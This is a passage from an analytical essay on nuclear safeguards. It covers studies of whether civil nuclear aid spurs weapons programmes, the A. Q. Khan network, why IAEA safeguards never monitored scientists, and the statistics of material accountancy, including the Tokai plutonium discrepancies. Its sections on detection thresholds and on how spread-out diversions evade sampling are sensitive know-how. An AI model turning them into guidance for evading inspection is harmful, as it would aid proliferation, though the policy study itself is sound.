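The tacit-knowledge argument therefore mostly adds a second obstacle to that of getting fissile material. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by Dennis in the CIA's journal, gives a partial list of what a country needs besides the will to build a bomb, including fissile material, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, money and institutions able to run a large project. A programme fails if it lacks any item it cannot replace, so inspectors can block it by guarding one such item well, whether or not the others are easy to get. The second obstacle also helps inspectors, because if a government needs further months or years to turn diverted material into a weapon, other governments have that much longer to respond to an IAEA alarm.

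Making fissile material also takes tacit knowledge, which complicates the explanation for why the material is scarce. A centrifuge plant needs people who can balance rotors and diagnose failures, and Libya had the machines but too few of these people. Hymans's finding that badly managed programmes fail despite having experts applies to enrichment and reactors as much as to weapon design.

Hymans (2011) goes further in a study of Yugoslavia under Tito, arguing that foreign civil nuclear aid may often have subtly but seriously hampered weapons programmes in developing countries. This contradicts the common fear that Atoms for Peace training and equipment would bring recipients closer to a bomb. Other political scientists have tried to settle the question with statistics.

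### Does civil help lead to weapons?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used the same agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, to compare countries that received different amounts of civil nuclear help. Those that received more were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats. The result held even for help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann supported the statistics with short histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes, and concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

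Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, a source of help that earlier studies had left out. They found a higher risk of weapons programmes among states that received its aid on the fuel cycle. If they are right, some of the agency's aid has added to the risk that its safeguards are meant to address.

Miller asked more narrowly whether countries that build nuclear power stations go on to seek weapons. For every country in each year from 1954 to 2000, the data record whether the country had a power reactor running or under construction and whether it began a weapons programme the following year. Miller then extended the comparison to whether weapons programmes succeeded, how well American intelligence judged them and how often the United States imposed sanctions.

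| Miller's comparison | With a power programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a weapon | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Chance that a country pursuing weapons faced US sanctions in a given year | 29% | 8.9% |

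The first row seems to support Fuhrmann, but countries with power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. Once Miller allowed for that, the odds of starting a weapons programme were about 1.4 times as high with a power programme as without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The odds were about seven times as high for countries with a substantial industrial base as for those without one. In seven of Miller's nine versions of the analysis, power programmes were associated with slightly lower odds of seeking weapons, but none of the nine results was statistically significant.

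Miller's explanation is political. A power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but it also attracts attention and makes the country dependent on foreign suppliers. In 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials discussing American demands over their nuclear activities favoured giving way, because they expected nuclear power to provide half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The sanctions and intelligence figures fit this account, although part of the intelligence result comes from analysts overestimating weapons programmes. They did so in 48 per cent of their assessments of countries with power reactors, against 15 per cent of assessments elsewhere.

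These findings rest on very few weapons programmes, which Miller acknowledges limits the statistical power of the tests. The percentages in the first row correspond to only about four programme starts among countries with power reactors and eleven among the rest. A single doubtful case can therefore change a result. If North Korea counts as having had a power programme, the success rates become 50 per cent for countries with a power programme and under 30 per cent for those without.

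The two sides also measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, including nuclear power agreements signed by more than twenty countries that never started building a power reactor. Some governments may have sought agreements because they were already interested in weapons, which would make the help look more dangerous than it was. Miller left out research reactors and did not test nuclear know-how in general, reasoning that nobody can build a weapon without some of it, so Miller's result does not refute Fuhrmann's claim about training scientists. Kaplow has since found that the factors that predict proliferation have changed over time, so neither study's findings necessarily apply today.

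For safeguards, the size of the risk matters more than its direction. Even the higher figure in the first row is about one chance in 200 a year. Inspectors who suspected every country with trained reactor engineers would nearly always be wrong.

### What A. Q. Khan carried

A. Q. Khan is the hardest case for the view that material matters more than people. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch engineering firm that supplied Urenco, where he had access to Urenco's technical documents. When he returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, he took drawings, his own experience and knowledge of which European firms made the parts. Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium within about a decade. Kemp's findings suggest that it might have done so without him, but probably later and with a less advanced centrifuge.

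Khan's stolen know-how helped Pakistan a great deal, but it was not enough to produce a bomb. The government also needed an enrichment plant at Kahuta, a large staff and years of purchases from the suppliers he had identified. American officials have long believed that China gave Pakistan a weapon design and some highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s, and Khan later wrote the same. China has denied helping. If China did supply the uranium, Pakistan accepted fissile material from abroad even though it already had Khan's know-how.

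From the late 1980s Khan's network sold equipment as well as advice to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran bought drawings and centrifuge components, and North Korea received complete centrifuges. Libya ordered a whole enrichment plant and received centrifuges, parts, uranium in the gaseous form that centrifuges process, and documents describing a weapon. A factory in Malaysia made components, and companies in Dubai handled the shipping.

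Khan's career is also the best argument for watching specialists. The drawings he copied in his theft from Urenco removed no uranium, so even the most careful inspector of the material accounts would have found nothing wrong. Outsiders had a better chance of noticing once his network began to manufacture and ship equipment. In October 2003 American and European officials diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and found crates of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Two months later the Libyan government announced that it was giving up its weapons programme.

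## Why did the designers of safeguards decide against monitoring scientists?

The idea of monitoring nuclear specialists is older than the IAEA. In March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, five consultants to the US State Department considered it as part of a worldwide inspection system. They concluded that the system would fail, partly because people would not tolerate it. Later negotiators do not seem to have reconsidered the idea. They argued about how much of a factory a foreign inspector could see, and safeguards came to exclude scientists largely as a side effect of those arguments.

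### The inspectors of 1946

The State Department wanted a plan for controlling atomic energy that the United States could propose to the United Nations. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, headed the committee in charge. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the committee's board of consultants. Oppenheimer was the board's only physicist, and the other three members were executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric.

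*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, starts from the fact that uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, so nobody could make a bomb without it. Thorium could also yield weapon material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to begin with. This is why one chapter is titled "The Problem Has Definable Boundaries". Control would have been vastly more difficult if scientists had expected to get atomic energy from clay or iron. Barnard and colleagues also believed that rich uranium deposits occurred only under special geological conditions, which limited the area that anyone would have to survey.

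The board's next conclusion complicates the case for counting uranium and leaving people alone. It unanimously decided that inspectors could not do the job while each country ran its own mines and plants. Some of the reasons were technical. Inspectors would have to cover every stage from raw material to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would also need to know as much as the operators and do their own research, since they could not look intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

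The board thought the human difficulties were worse. It cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, an enrichment plant like K-25, would need 300 inspectors. The IAEA's core inspectorate for the whole world is smaller than that today. The 300 would check accounts and measuring instruments and question individuals regardless of rank. The board added that it would be especially important to check "the location and employment of scientists and many technologists, probably including students".

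That sentence is the closest thing in the history of safeguards to a proposal for monitoring scientists. The board thought that inspection alone would require such monitoring, and it counted this as a reason against relying on inspection.

The board expected inspection to bring large numbers of foreigners with special privileges into mines and factories, where they would ask close questions and see industrial secrets. It thought Americans would find this exposure of secrets as obnoxious as anyone else would. Governments might tolerate diplomats doubting their good faith in private talks, but inspectors who acted on those doubts among ordinary citizens would cause political trouble at home and abroad. Sooner or later some official would threaten or bribe an inspector, or be accused of it. The work would also be dreary, and the board doubted that anyone good enough to do it would want it. It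 compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition in the United States.

The board also objected on principle to proposals to ban atomic research altogether, writing that attempts to confine the inquiring mind had always failed and had led to inquisitions and secret police. It did not apply this argument directly to tracking scientists, but the two ideas are close.

### A plan to own the uranium

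The board proposed giving dangerous work to an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium ore and run the plants that produced fissile material. Countries would keep the activities that the board considered safe, including a good deal of research.

This would have made the inspectors' job much easier. Under ordinary inspection, a country could lawfully mine uranium, and inspectors had to work out what it intended to do with it. Under the board's plan, the mine itself would be illegal, so finding one would be a clear warning of danger, whatever its owner said it was for. So would finding a reactor built outside the authority. The board did not apply this reasoning to scientists, but it seems to follow that inspectors would have had little need to track them. Knowing where a physicist works helps an inspector mainly as a clue to a government's purpose, and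 the plan made purpose almost irrelevant.

The board also wanted to employ able scientists rather than police them. An authority that did research and built power plants would attract good people, who would recognise new dangers that an ordinary police force would miss. The plan would even have spread knowledge, since Acheson's committee accepted, in the letter that forwarded the report, that the United States would have to disclose secret information in stages. The committee estimated that the first disclosure could shorten a capable country's five-year weapons programme by as much as a year, but still recommended the plan.

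Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The Baruch Plan kept international ownership and added punishments that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union replied five days later with a proposal to ban the weapons first. It objected to foreign ownership of its industry and to losing its veto. The American plan also allowed the United States to keep making bombs until some later stage of the transition. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, records that the negotiators admitted a stalemate in May 1948 and suspended their talks in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb by then.

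With international ownership no longer an option, governments were left with national programmes and inspectors, the combination the board had rejected. Ozga (2001) argues in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, a doctoral thesis that draws on official records, that governments knew the weaknesses of this system but thought an imperfect system better than none. If the board was right about what inspection required, an agency of this kind should have kept track of scientists.

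### Access to "any person"

The IAEA's founders did give its inspectors a right to see people. Twelve governments drafted the agency's Statute in early 1956, and a conference of 81 states completed it in New York that October. Article XII.A.6 lets inspectors visit every place and see all data whenever they want, and gives them access to "any person" whose job involves material, equipment or facilities under safeguards.

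Three conditions tie this right to the material. The person's job must involve safeguarded items, so the right does not cover a weapons theorist who never goes near a safeguarded plant. Inspectors may use it only as necessary to account for nuclear material and to check that the recipient is keeping its promises. It also applies only "to the extent relevant" to a project that the agency supports or an arrangement that governments have asked the agency to safeguard. An inspector could therefore question a reactor's manager about missing fuel, but could not follow the manager's former colleagues to their new jobs.

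India secured the wording about relevance. According to Ozga, it argued with support from Ceylon, Egypt, Indonesia and others that safeguards were discriminatory because they would apply to countries that needed help but not to those that supplied it. Poland wanted states' sovereign rights to override all obligations under the Statute. The conference rejected this, but the final text requires the agency to observe those rights, subject to the Statute's provisions. Delegates also added a clause forbidding staff to disclose industrial secrets.

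American officials had meanwhile estimated for themselves what inspection would take. Myron Kratzer, a chemical engineer who later negotiated for the United States, described the estimates in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* (2005), a recorded discussion among people who had shaped safeguards. In separate studies of a plutonium complex, probably modelled on Hanford, and an enrichment complex like Oak Ridge, the officials concluded that an international inspectorate would need hundreds of people at each. They decided to begin with small research reactors and work upwards. Under separate agreements with countries that bought American reactors, the United States carried out dozens of inspections with a staff of about five.

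Those American agreements gave inspectors the same broad rights without the words about relevance, and Kratzer remembered no country asking for details of how inspectors would use those rights. The IAEA had less freedom, because the Soviet Union and many other members refused to accept inspections until the agency had specified what they would involve. Its first safeguards document therefore scheduled between zero and six routine inspections a year for reactors of up to 100 megawatts of heat. The United States preserved the principle of access at all times by having the document also allow special inspections, and later by restoring unlimited access for large reactors. But routine practice had begun to move from a general right of access towards a schedule.

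### Strategic points

Before the NPT, safeguards had mostly applied to particular reactors or shipments of fuel. Under the treaty, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries would have to open their entire civil nuclear industries to inspectors, while their competitors in the five nuclear-weapon states had no such duty. The countries facing these inspections set out to make them as light as possible.

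West Germany had the most bargaining power. Kratzer recalled a general view that the treaty would fail without it, because so many governments, above all the Soviet one, worried about a German bomb. West German officials expected nuclear power to become a major export industry. They feared that inspectors would pass industrial secrets to their home governments and that visits would disrupt the plants. West Germany also belonged to Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which had its own inspectors and wanted to limit the IAEA's involvement. According to Ozga, Euratom's members valued this arrangement partly as protection against spying from the East. In October 1967 Euratom set a condition for joining the treaty: controls should apply to nuclear materials and not to facilities.

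Wolf Häfele, of the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe, made a technical version of the same demand. He argued that inspectors did not need to roam through a plant if they could measure material as it passed well-chosen places, which he called strategic points. Any material that went in had to come out or still be there, so what happened in between could remain private. West German and American officials worked out treaty language on this basis in Bonn and Washington while the main talks continued in Geneva.

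This account of Häfele's part rests mainly on Kratzer's memory more than three decades later, and Kratzer may have given him too much credit for the idea. Ozga finds that French delegates pressed for inspection based on tracking material at strategic points as early as 1956, also to keep costs and burdens down. The Karlsruhe researchers' contribution was probably to develop the idea into a full system, which they published in May 1968.

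The NPT, which opened for signature that July, adopted the idea in its preamble, where the parties express support for the principle of effectively safeguarding the flow of nuclear material "by use of instruments and other techniques at certain strategic points". The Soviet Union had opposed this until the West Germans convinced it that they would not join otherwise. IAEA officials also protested, and American officials replied bluntly that the agency existed to serve its members. Kratzer did not think the United States had conceded much, saying that inspectors go where the material is and have no reason to inspect the lavatories.

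A preamble states aims without creating detailed duties, and the Americans made sure that inspections would not be restricted to strategic points. Still, by 1968 governments had agreed that they wanted inspectors to track material with instruments at selected places.

### Writing the model agreement

In April 1970, the IAEA's Board of Governors set up a Safeguards Committee to work out the details. *The History of the Starting Point* (Vestergaard, 2016) reports that the committee had about 50 member states and held 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971. The committee produced INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements.

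Many delegates arrived with lists of things inspectors should not do. Japan wanted to abolish unannounced visits and to stop the agency from stationing inspectors in countries with large plants. West Germany proposed arranging inspections to inconvenience the state as little as possible. Australia's delegate objected to a proposal that the agency check information from any source. The delegate argued that the agency would then have to follow up one state's accusations against another, which would amount to "police procedures". The committee left the most restrictive proposals out of the text, but it addressed the underlying complaints by limiting what inspectors would routinely do.

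The broad right of 1956 and the routine of 1971 compare as follows:

| | Statute, 1956 | Routine inspections under INFCIRC/153, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| What safeguards cover | Projects and arrangements placed under them | All nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Places | All places | Strategic points fixed in advance |
| Information | All data | The minimum needed, mainly accounting records |
| Timing | At all times | Up to a yearly maximum of inspection effort |
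| People | Anyone whose job involves safeguarded items | No mention |

Safeguards came to cover far more, but inspectors had less access. Other paragraphs require the agency to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development, avoid undue interference in its plants and protect commercial secrets. A government can insist that inspectors study sensitive design information on its own premises. It can also refuse individual inspectors, so in this respect the system came to screen inspectors more than the people they inspect.

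Five of the negotiators described the outcome in the IAEA's bulletin soon afterwards. Ungerer (1971), writing for West Germany in *Safeguards*, listed the guarantees against undue interference as the provisions most important to states with large nuclear industries. Kratzer, writing alongside Ungerer, explained that strategic points would give inspectors less opportunity to pick up commercially valuable information. I. P. Morokhov, for the Soviet Union, praised the same protections. The five disagreed little, although their governments had been on opposite sides for much of the previous decade.

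Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company came closest to explaining why the new system relied so little on watching people. Imai wrote that safeguards should rest on statistical analysis of the flow of material, with objective procedures that were the same for everyone, and should not become "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder" or a form of international spying. Imai saw sending inspectors as only one method among many, and thought occasional human observation might not be the most reliable.

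INFCIRC/153 does not forbid inspectors from talking to people, and Kratzer pointed out in 2005 that they had always done so during their visits. Officials had sometimes debated how far the Statute's right to see people extended, and whether an inspector could use it to see a head of state, but Kratzer dismissed the question as pointless. The negotiators also meant the limits to apply to routine work. Near the end of the talks, even Japan's ambassador said that an agency still unsatisfied after further inspections could exercise its right of access at any time and in any place.

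### Weighing the explanations

No document from these negotiations appears to explain why safeguards do not monitor scientists. After 1946, nobody seems to have proposed such monitoring, so the negotiators did not have to give a reason for refusing it. Any explanation is therefore partly an inference from what they did argue about.

The scarcity of fissile material explains why counting it was worthwhile, but doesn't establish why the designers of safeguards left scientists out. No weapon can be made without fissile material, and few countries can produce it, so inspectors could do useful work without tracking people. The 1946 board openly relied on this argument, yet still wrote that inspectors would also have to keep track of scientists.

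Inspectors can also measure material, and the record supports this reason more directly. The preamble to the NPT mentions instruments, and Imai preferred statistics to human observation partly because they treat every country alike. A government can dispute an inspector's impression of an engineer more easily than it can dispute a weight. However, Imai was comparing two ways of checking a plant, so extending that preference to checking where physicists worked requires a further, small inference.

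Cost certainly kept the system small. Estimates of hundreds of inspectors for one site frightened officials in the 1950s, and in 1971 the poorer members agreed to the new safeguards only after the committee had, in effect, frozen their contributions. But governments did not always choose the cheapest option. They turned down extensive use of resident inspectors, who would have saved on travel, because they did not want them living near the plants. Jiri Beranek, a Czech adviser on safeguards for many years, told Ozga that strategic points had made the work more expensive and complicated. Nobody seems to have worked out what following scientists would cost, and a register of names might well have been cheaper than 300 inspectors at a single plant.

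The IAEA's duty to promote nuclear energy may also have counted against monitoring scientists. The Statute tells the agency to encourage the exchange and training of scientists, so it would have had to monitor the same people it was helping to train. Several members also defended the agency's promotional work during the talks on INFCIRC/153, insisting that safeguards must not reduce its technical assistance. This evidence makes a system for monitoring scientists hard to imagine at the IAEA, but it is circumstantial, and this explanation has the least direct support of those considered here.

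Ozga mentions another possibility. American representatives told an IAEA official at the time that the agency need not search for secret programmes, because the United States would pass on information when necessary. If other governments took the same view, they may have regarded watching people as work for their intelligence services, which already did it without needing the consent of the country concerned. One official's recollection is weak evidence for this, but it fits the agency's lack of interest in undeclared activities during its first decades.

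Sovereignty and commercial secrecy are by far the best-supported reasons. They also explain the timing, which the properties of plutonium and uranium cannot, because those did not change between 1956 and 1971. During that period, large industrial countries had to accept inspectors throughout their civil programmes, and the right to see any person disappeared from the working text. The same interests also limited the counting of material. The United States and IAEA officials wanted full safeguards to begin with uranium concentrate, the product of ore-processing plants, but South Africa, a uranium producer, refused, and the committee settled on a later starting point.

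The weakness of this explanation is that delegates complained that inspectors might disrupt plants or learn about blueprints and production methods, but said little about the privacy of scientists. Governments that would not let a blueprint leave the country would surely have objected to a foreign register of their physicists, but they never had to raise that objection.

The only direct testimony about leaving people out comes from a later negotiation, over the Additional Protocol in the 1990s. IAEA officials discussed at length whether the protocol should give inspectors access to individuals. Richard Hooper, who managed the work, told the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory discussion that they left this out of their draft because experience had convinced them that inspectors would see the right people only if the state cooperated, whatever its legal obligations. He added that compulsory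 access would have conflicted with constitutional privacy rights in most countries, and that an absolute obligation "had no chance". The officials were discussing interviews, a much milder measure than tracking where scientists and students worked.

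## How does material accountancy detect a diversion?

The model agreement of 1971 made material accountancy the main method of safeguards. As in a stocktake, the operator of a nuclear plant records what comes in and goes out, measures the stock periodically and compares the result with the books. IAEA inspectors then check the operator's figures with their own instruments. A diversion should appear as a shortage. But a plant that handles tonnes of powder or liquid nearly always has a small apparent shortage or surplus, because no measurement is exact. Much of the method therefore consists of deciding how large a shortage must be before it indicates more than measurement error.

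### Setting up the books

The accounts start from the design of the plant. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked governments to describe a new facility as soon as they decide to build it. Previously, they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency uses the description to divide the plant into material balance areas, where it must be possible to measure every transfer in or out and to establish the total stock when necessary. A state can ask for a separate area around a process that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can measure the material on either side of it. This arrangement applies the bargain West Germany wanted in the 1960s to a single step in a factory.

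Within each area, the agency picks key measurement points, where the material is in a measurable form. These include the entrances, exits and stores.

The operator records the weight of each batch, in grams for plutonium, and the isotopic composition of any uranium or plutonium. Operators also record how they run the plant. An inspector can use the heat a reactor has produced, for example, to estimate how much plutonium should have formed in its fuel. A national authority collects the accounts and reports to the IAEA in Vienna, where analysts match the shipments that one state reports with the receipts that another reports.

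Usually once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory, which means measuring all the nuclear material in the area. At a large plant this takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment, according to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014). Inspectors come at the same time or soon afterwards to verify the result.

### The balance

The operator can now calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

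**MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − measured closing inventory**

Receipts include anything that adds to the stock, such as plutonium formed in a reactor, and shipments include anything that reduces it, such as measured waste. Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 2,000 and ships 1,900. According to the records, 600 kilograms should be left. If the operator finds 597, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kilograms. The MUF is negative when the operator finds more than the recorded amount.

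In most reactors and storage facilities, the material stays in separate items, such as fuel assemblies or sealed cans, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero. Any other figure means that someone made a mistake or an item is missing. Enrichment plants, fuel factories and reprocessing plants handle material in bulk, as gas, powder or liquid. The IAEA expects a nonzero MUF at these plants, partly because of measurement error and partly because material gets stuck in pipes and equipment.

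The material balance is reliable only if its figures are correct. A government that removed plutonium could keep accurate books and hope that the shortage passed for measurement error. Inspectors would then look for the loss in the material unaccounted for (MUF). Or the government could falsify the books to show that the plutonium was still there. The operator's MUF would then look normal, and inspectors could discover the loss only by taking their own measurements of the containers.

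Inspectors can weigh a container, identify the isotopes inside it, and estimate the amount of plutonium by counting neutrons. Spent fuel under water gives off a faint blue glow, so an inspector looking down through a special viewer can tell real fuel from a dummy without lifting it out. For the most accurate results, inspectors take small samples for chemical analysis. Many of these samples go to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria.

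### Seals and cameras

Once inspectors have measured a container's contents, they can seal it so that they do not have to measure everything again at each visit. The seal shows whether anyone has opened the container, although it does not prevent them from doing so. The simplest seals have unique markings and can be used only once. Others run a fibre-optic loop through the lid and record every opening. Cameras record activity while inspectors are away, and radiation detectors at doorways can register nuclear material passing through.

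Together, these devices give inspectors continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that material they have already measured is still where they left it. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors can no longer rely on the old measurement and have to measure the material again, although the failure does not prove that anything is missing.

### How quickly inspectors must notice

A shortage found too late is of little use, so the IAEA set its timeliness goals with an eye to how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into weapon components. The conversion times below come from the agency's glossary, and the goals from Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

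| Material | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times rest on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out transport and final assembly. But the one-month goal is longer than the corresponding conversion times, so inspectors could meet it and still raise the alarm only after a well-prepared government had finished converting the material.

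The goals apply to an abrupt diversion, in which a whole significant quantity is removed at once. The agency allows a year to detect a gradual diversion, made up of many small removals. It may also accept longer detection times in states for which it has drawn the broader conclusion.

### Two hundred cans

The statistics are simplest for a store of countable items. Suppose a store holds 200 sealed cans, each containing 1 kilogram of plutonium. To take one significant quantity by emptying cans, a diverter has to empty eight. Inspectors do not need to open all 200, but they must choose at random so that nobody can know in advance which cans are safe to empty.

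If they check a quarter of the cans, each empty one has a 75 per cent chance of escaping. The chance that all eight escape is about 0.75 multiplied by itself eight times, or 10 per cent. The IAEA's formula runs this reasoning backwards to find the size of the sample:

**n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))**

N is the number of cans, d is the number the diverter has to empty, and β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion. With N = 200, d = 8 and β = 0.10, the formula gives 50.02, which the IAEA would round up to 51. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation shows that checking 50 cans is enough, with a 9.5 per cent chance of missing all eight. If inspectors accepted an even chance of missing the diversion, they would need to check 17 cans.

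A more careful diverter might take a little from many cans. That makes it more likely that the sample includes an affected can, but the inspector then needs a better instrument to notice anything wrong with it:

| How 8 kg leaves the store | Cans affected | Cans to check for a 90 per cent chance | Loss the instrument must notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the plutonium from some cans | 8 | 51 | 100 per cent |
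| Half the plutonium from some cans | 16 | 27 | 50 per cent |
| A tenth of the plutonium from some cans | 80 | 6 | 10 per cent |

These figures hold only if the instrument never misses a loss of the size it is meant to find. In practice, inspectors cannot know which approach a diverter has chosen, so they divide the sample among methods. They might check many cans with a quick detector, fewer with a more accurate one and a handful by chemical analysis.

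The number of cans inspectors must check also grows with the size of the store. In a store of 2,000 cans, they would still have to check about a quarter, or 501, to find the same eight empty ones. Seals save the most work in large stores, because inspectors can check a seal much faster than they can measure plutonium.

### Eight tonnes in solution

In a reprocessing plant, the plutonium moves through tanks and pipes in solution until the end of the process, so the operator can't count cans and has to calculate its weight from the volume and concentration of the liquid. Each measurement has an error. The IAEA's analysts combine the errors in all four terms of the balance into one figure, the standard error of the MUF. If nobody has taken anything and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the MUF will be within one standard error of zero about two times in three, and within two standard errors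 about 95 per cent of the time.

If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent, the standard error of its yearly balance is about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Analysts have to decide how large a MUF should trigger an investigation. If they accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kilograms.

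A real loss of 132 kilograms would set off that alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To have a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss must be larger than the threshold by another 1.645 standard errors:

**Smallest reliably detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg**

That is nearly 33 significant quantities. If somebody removed one, 8 kilograms, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if nobody had removed anything, so in practice the yearly balance cannot detect a loss that small. Allowing fewer false alarms raises the smallest reliably detectable loss. At a false alarm probability of 1 per cent, which the IAEA's glossary gives as typical, it rises to about 318 kilograms.

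The 1 per cent measurement error is the agency's own figure. Its glossary lists the uncertainty it expects when an operator closes a balance at different kinds of plant:

| Type of plant or store | Expected uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Reprocessing, uranium | 0.8% |
| Reprocessing, plutonium | 1% |
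| Separate scrap storage | 4% |
| Separate waste storage | 25% |

The agency set these values in the 1970s from operating experience, and they were still in the 2022 edition. The IAEA (2022) also publishes target values for individual measurements, which it updates regularly from a database covering more than 30 years of inspections. A well-run modern plant may do better than the 1970s values, but to detect a diversion of 8 kilograms a year with the same confidence, the plant in the example would need an overall error of about 0.03 per cent, a thirtyfold improvement.

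Reprocessing is the worst case. A fuel factory that handled 1,000 tonnes of uranium a year at 4 per cent enrichment would process 40,000 kilograms of uranium-235. With an error of 0.3 per cent, material accountancy could reliably detect a loss of about 395 kilograms, or a little over five significant quantities.

### More frequent balances

One remedy is to close the balance more often. Less plutonium passes through the plant in a month than in a year, so an error of 1 per cent amounts to fewer kilograms. For the same plant:

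| Balance closed | Plutonium per balance | Standard error | Reliably detectable abrupt loss | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 5% |
| Monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg | 46% |
| Weekly | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg | 93% |

Monthly balances reduce the detectable loss from 33 significant quantities to fewer than three, and weekly ones reduce it to less than one. But more frequent balances make a false alarm during the year more likely, as the last column shows, because each balance is a separate test with a 5 per cent chance of one. If analysts raise the threshold so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole year is 5 per cent, the detectable loss rises to about 28.5 kilograms with monthly balances and 7.3 with weekly ones.

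The improvement applies to abrupt losses. Someone who took 8 kilograms in equal monthly amounts over a year would remove about 670 grams each time, a tenth of the monthly standard error. To catch this, analysts add up the monthly results, but how much that helps depends on the kind of error. Random errors partly cancel out, and if all the errors were random, the smallest detectable loss for the year would be about 76 kilograms. Systematic errors do not cancel because they repeat every month, as when a tank's calibration makes every reading 1 per cent too high. With errors like these, the smallest detectable loss goes back to 263 kilograms.

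These calculations assume that the only error is in measuring the plutonium flowing through the plant, and that the operator knows exactly how much is inside at the start and end of each period. This simplification matters little for a yearly balance, when the operator has cleaned out the equipment. It matters a great deal for a weekly one, when there is no time to do so and instruments have to estimate the plutonium in the tanks while the plant is running. Kuperman and colleagues cite an uncertainty of 6 per cent for one such system in Japan. If the tanks held 100 kilograms, the error would be 6 kilograms, four times the weekly standard error in the table.

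### Three discrepancies at Tokai

Japan's problems at Tokai, a nuclear site north-east of Tokyo, are the most instructive, partly because Japan has cooperated with the IAEA and nobody has seriously accused it of diverting plutonium.

A factory there began making fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides in 1988. Plutonium powder stuck to the insides of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handled it. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms, more than eight significant quantities. The operator had an instrument for measuring the powder in place, but its uncertainty was about 15 per cent, or 10 kilograms on a total of that size. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the measurement was too imprecise for the IAEA to rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

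The agency asked the operator to cut open the gloveboxes, but the operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the dispute public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant, spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the material unaccounted for was below 10 kilograms. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within one month.

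The site also stored scrap from decades of fuel research, which according to press reports contained 100 to 150 kilograms of plutonium. Much of it was so impure that instruments could measure it only to within 10 to 50 per cent. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme to make the scrap uniform enough to measure accurately.

The largest discrepancy was at Tokai's reprocessing plant. In January 2003 Japan admitted that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than the spent fuel should have contained, a difference of about 25 significant quantities. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to the fuel's metal casings and 29 to radioactive decay, which left 59 unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since the plutonium in waste and casings is particularly hard to measure.

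The 206 kilograms came to nearly 3 per cent of all the plutonium the plant had processed, so the total must have been around 7 tonnes. The unexplained 59 kilograms is less than 1 per cent of that total, which is within the error the IAEA expects of such a plant, but it is also more than seven significant quantities. No later inventory can resolve the discrepancy, because the Japan Atomic Energy Agency decided in 2014 to scrap the plant, which could not easily meet the safety rules adopted after the Fukushima accident, as The Japan Times (2018) reported.

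### Miller, Lyman and Rokkasho

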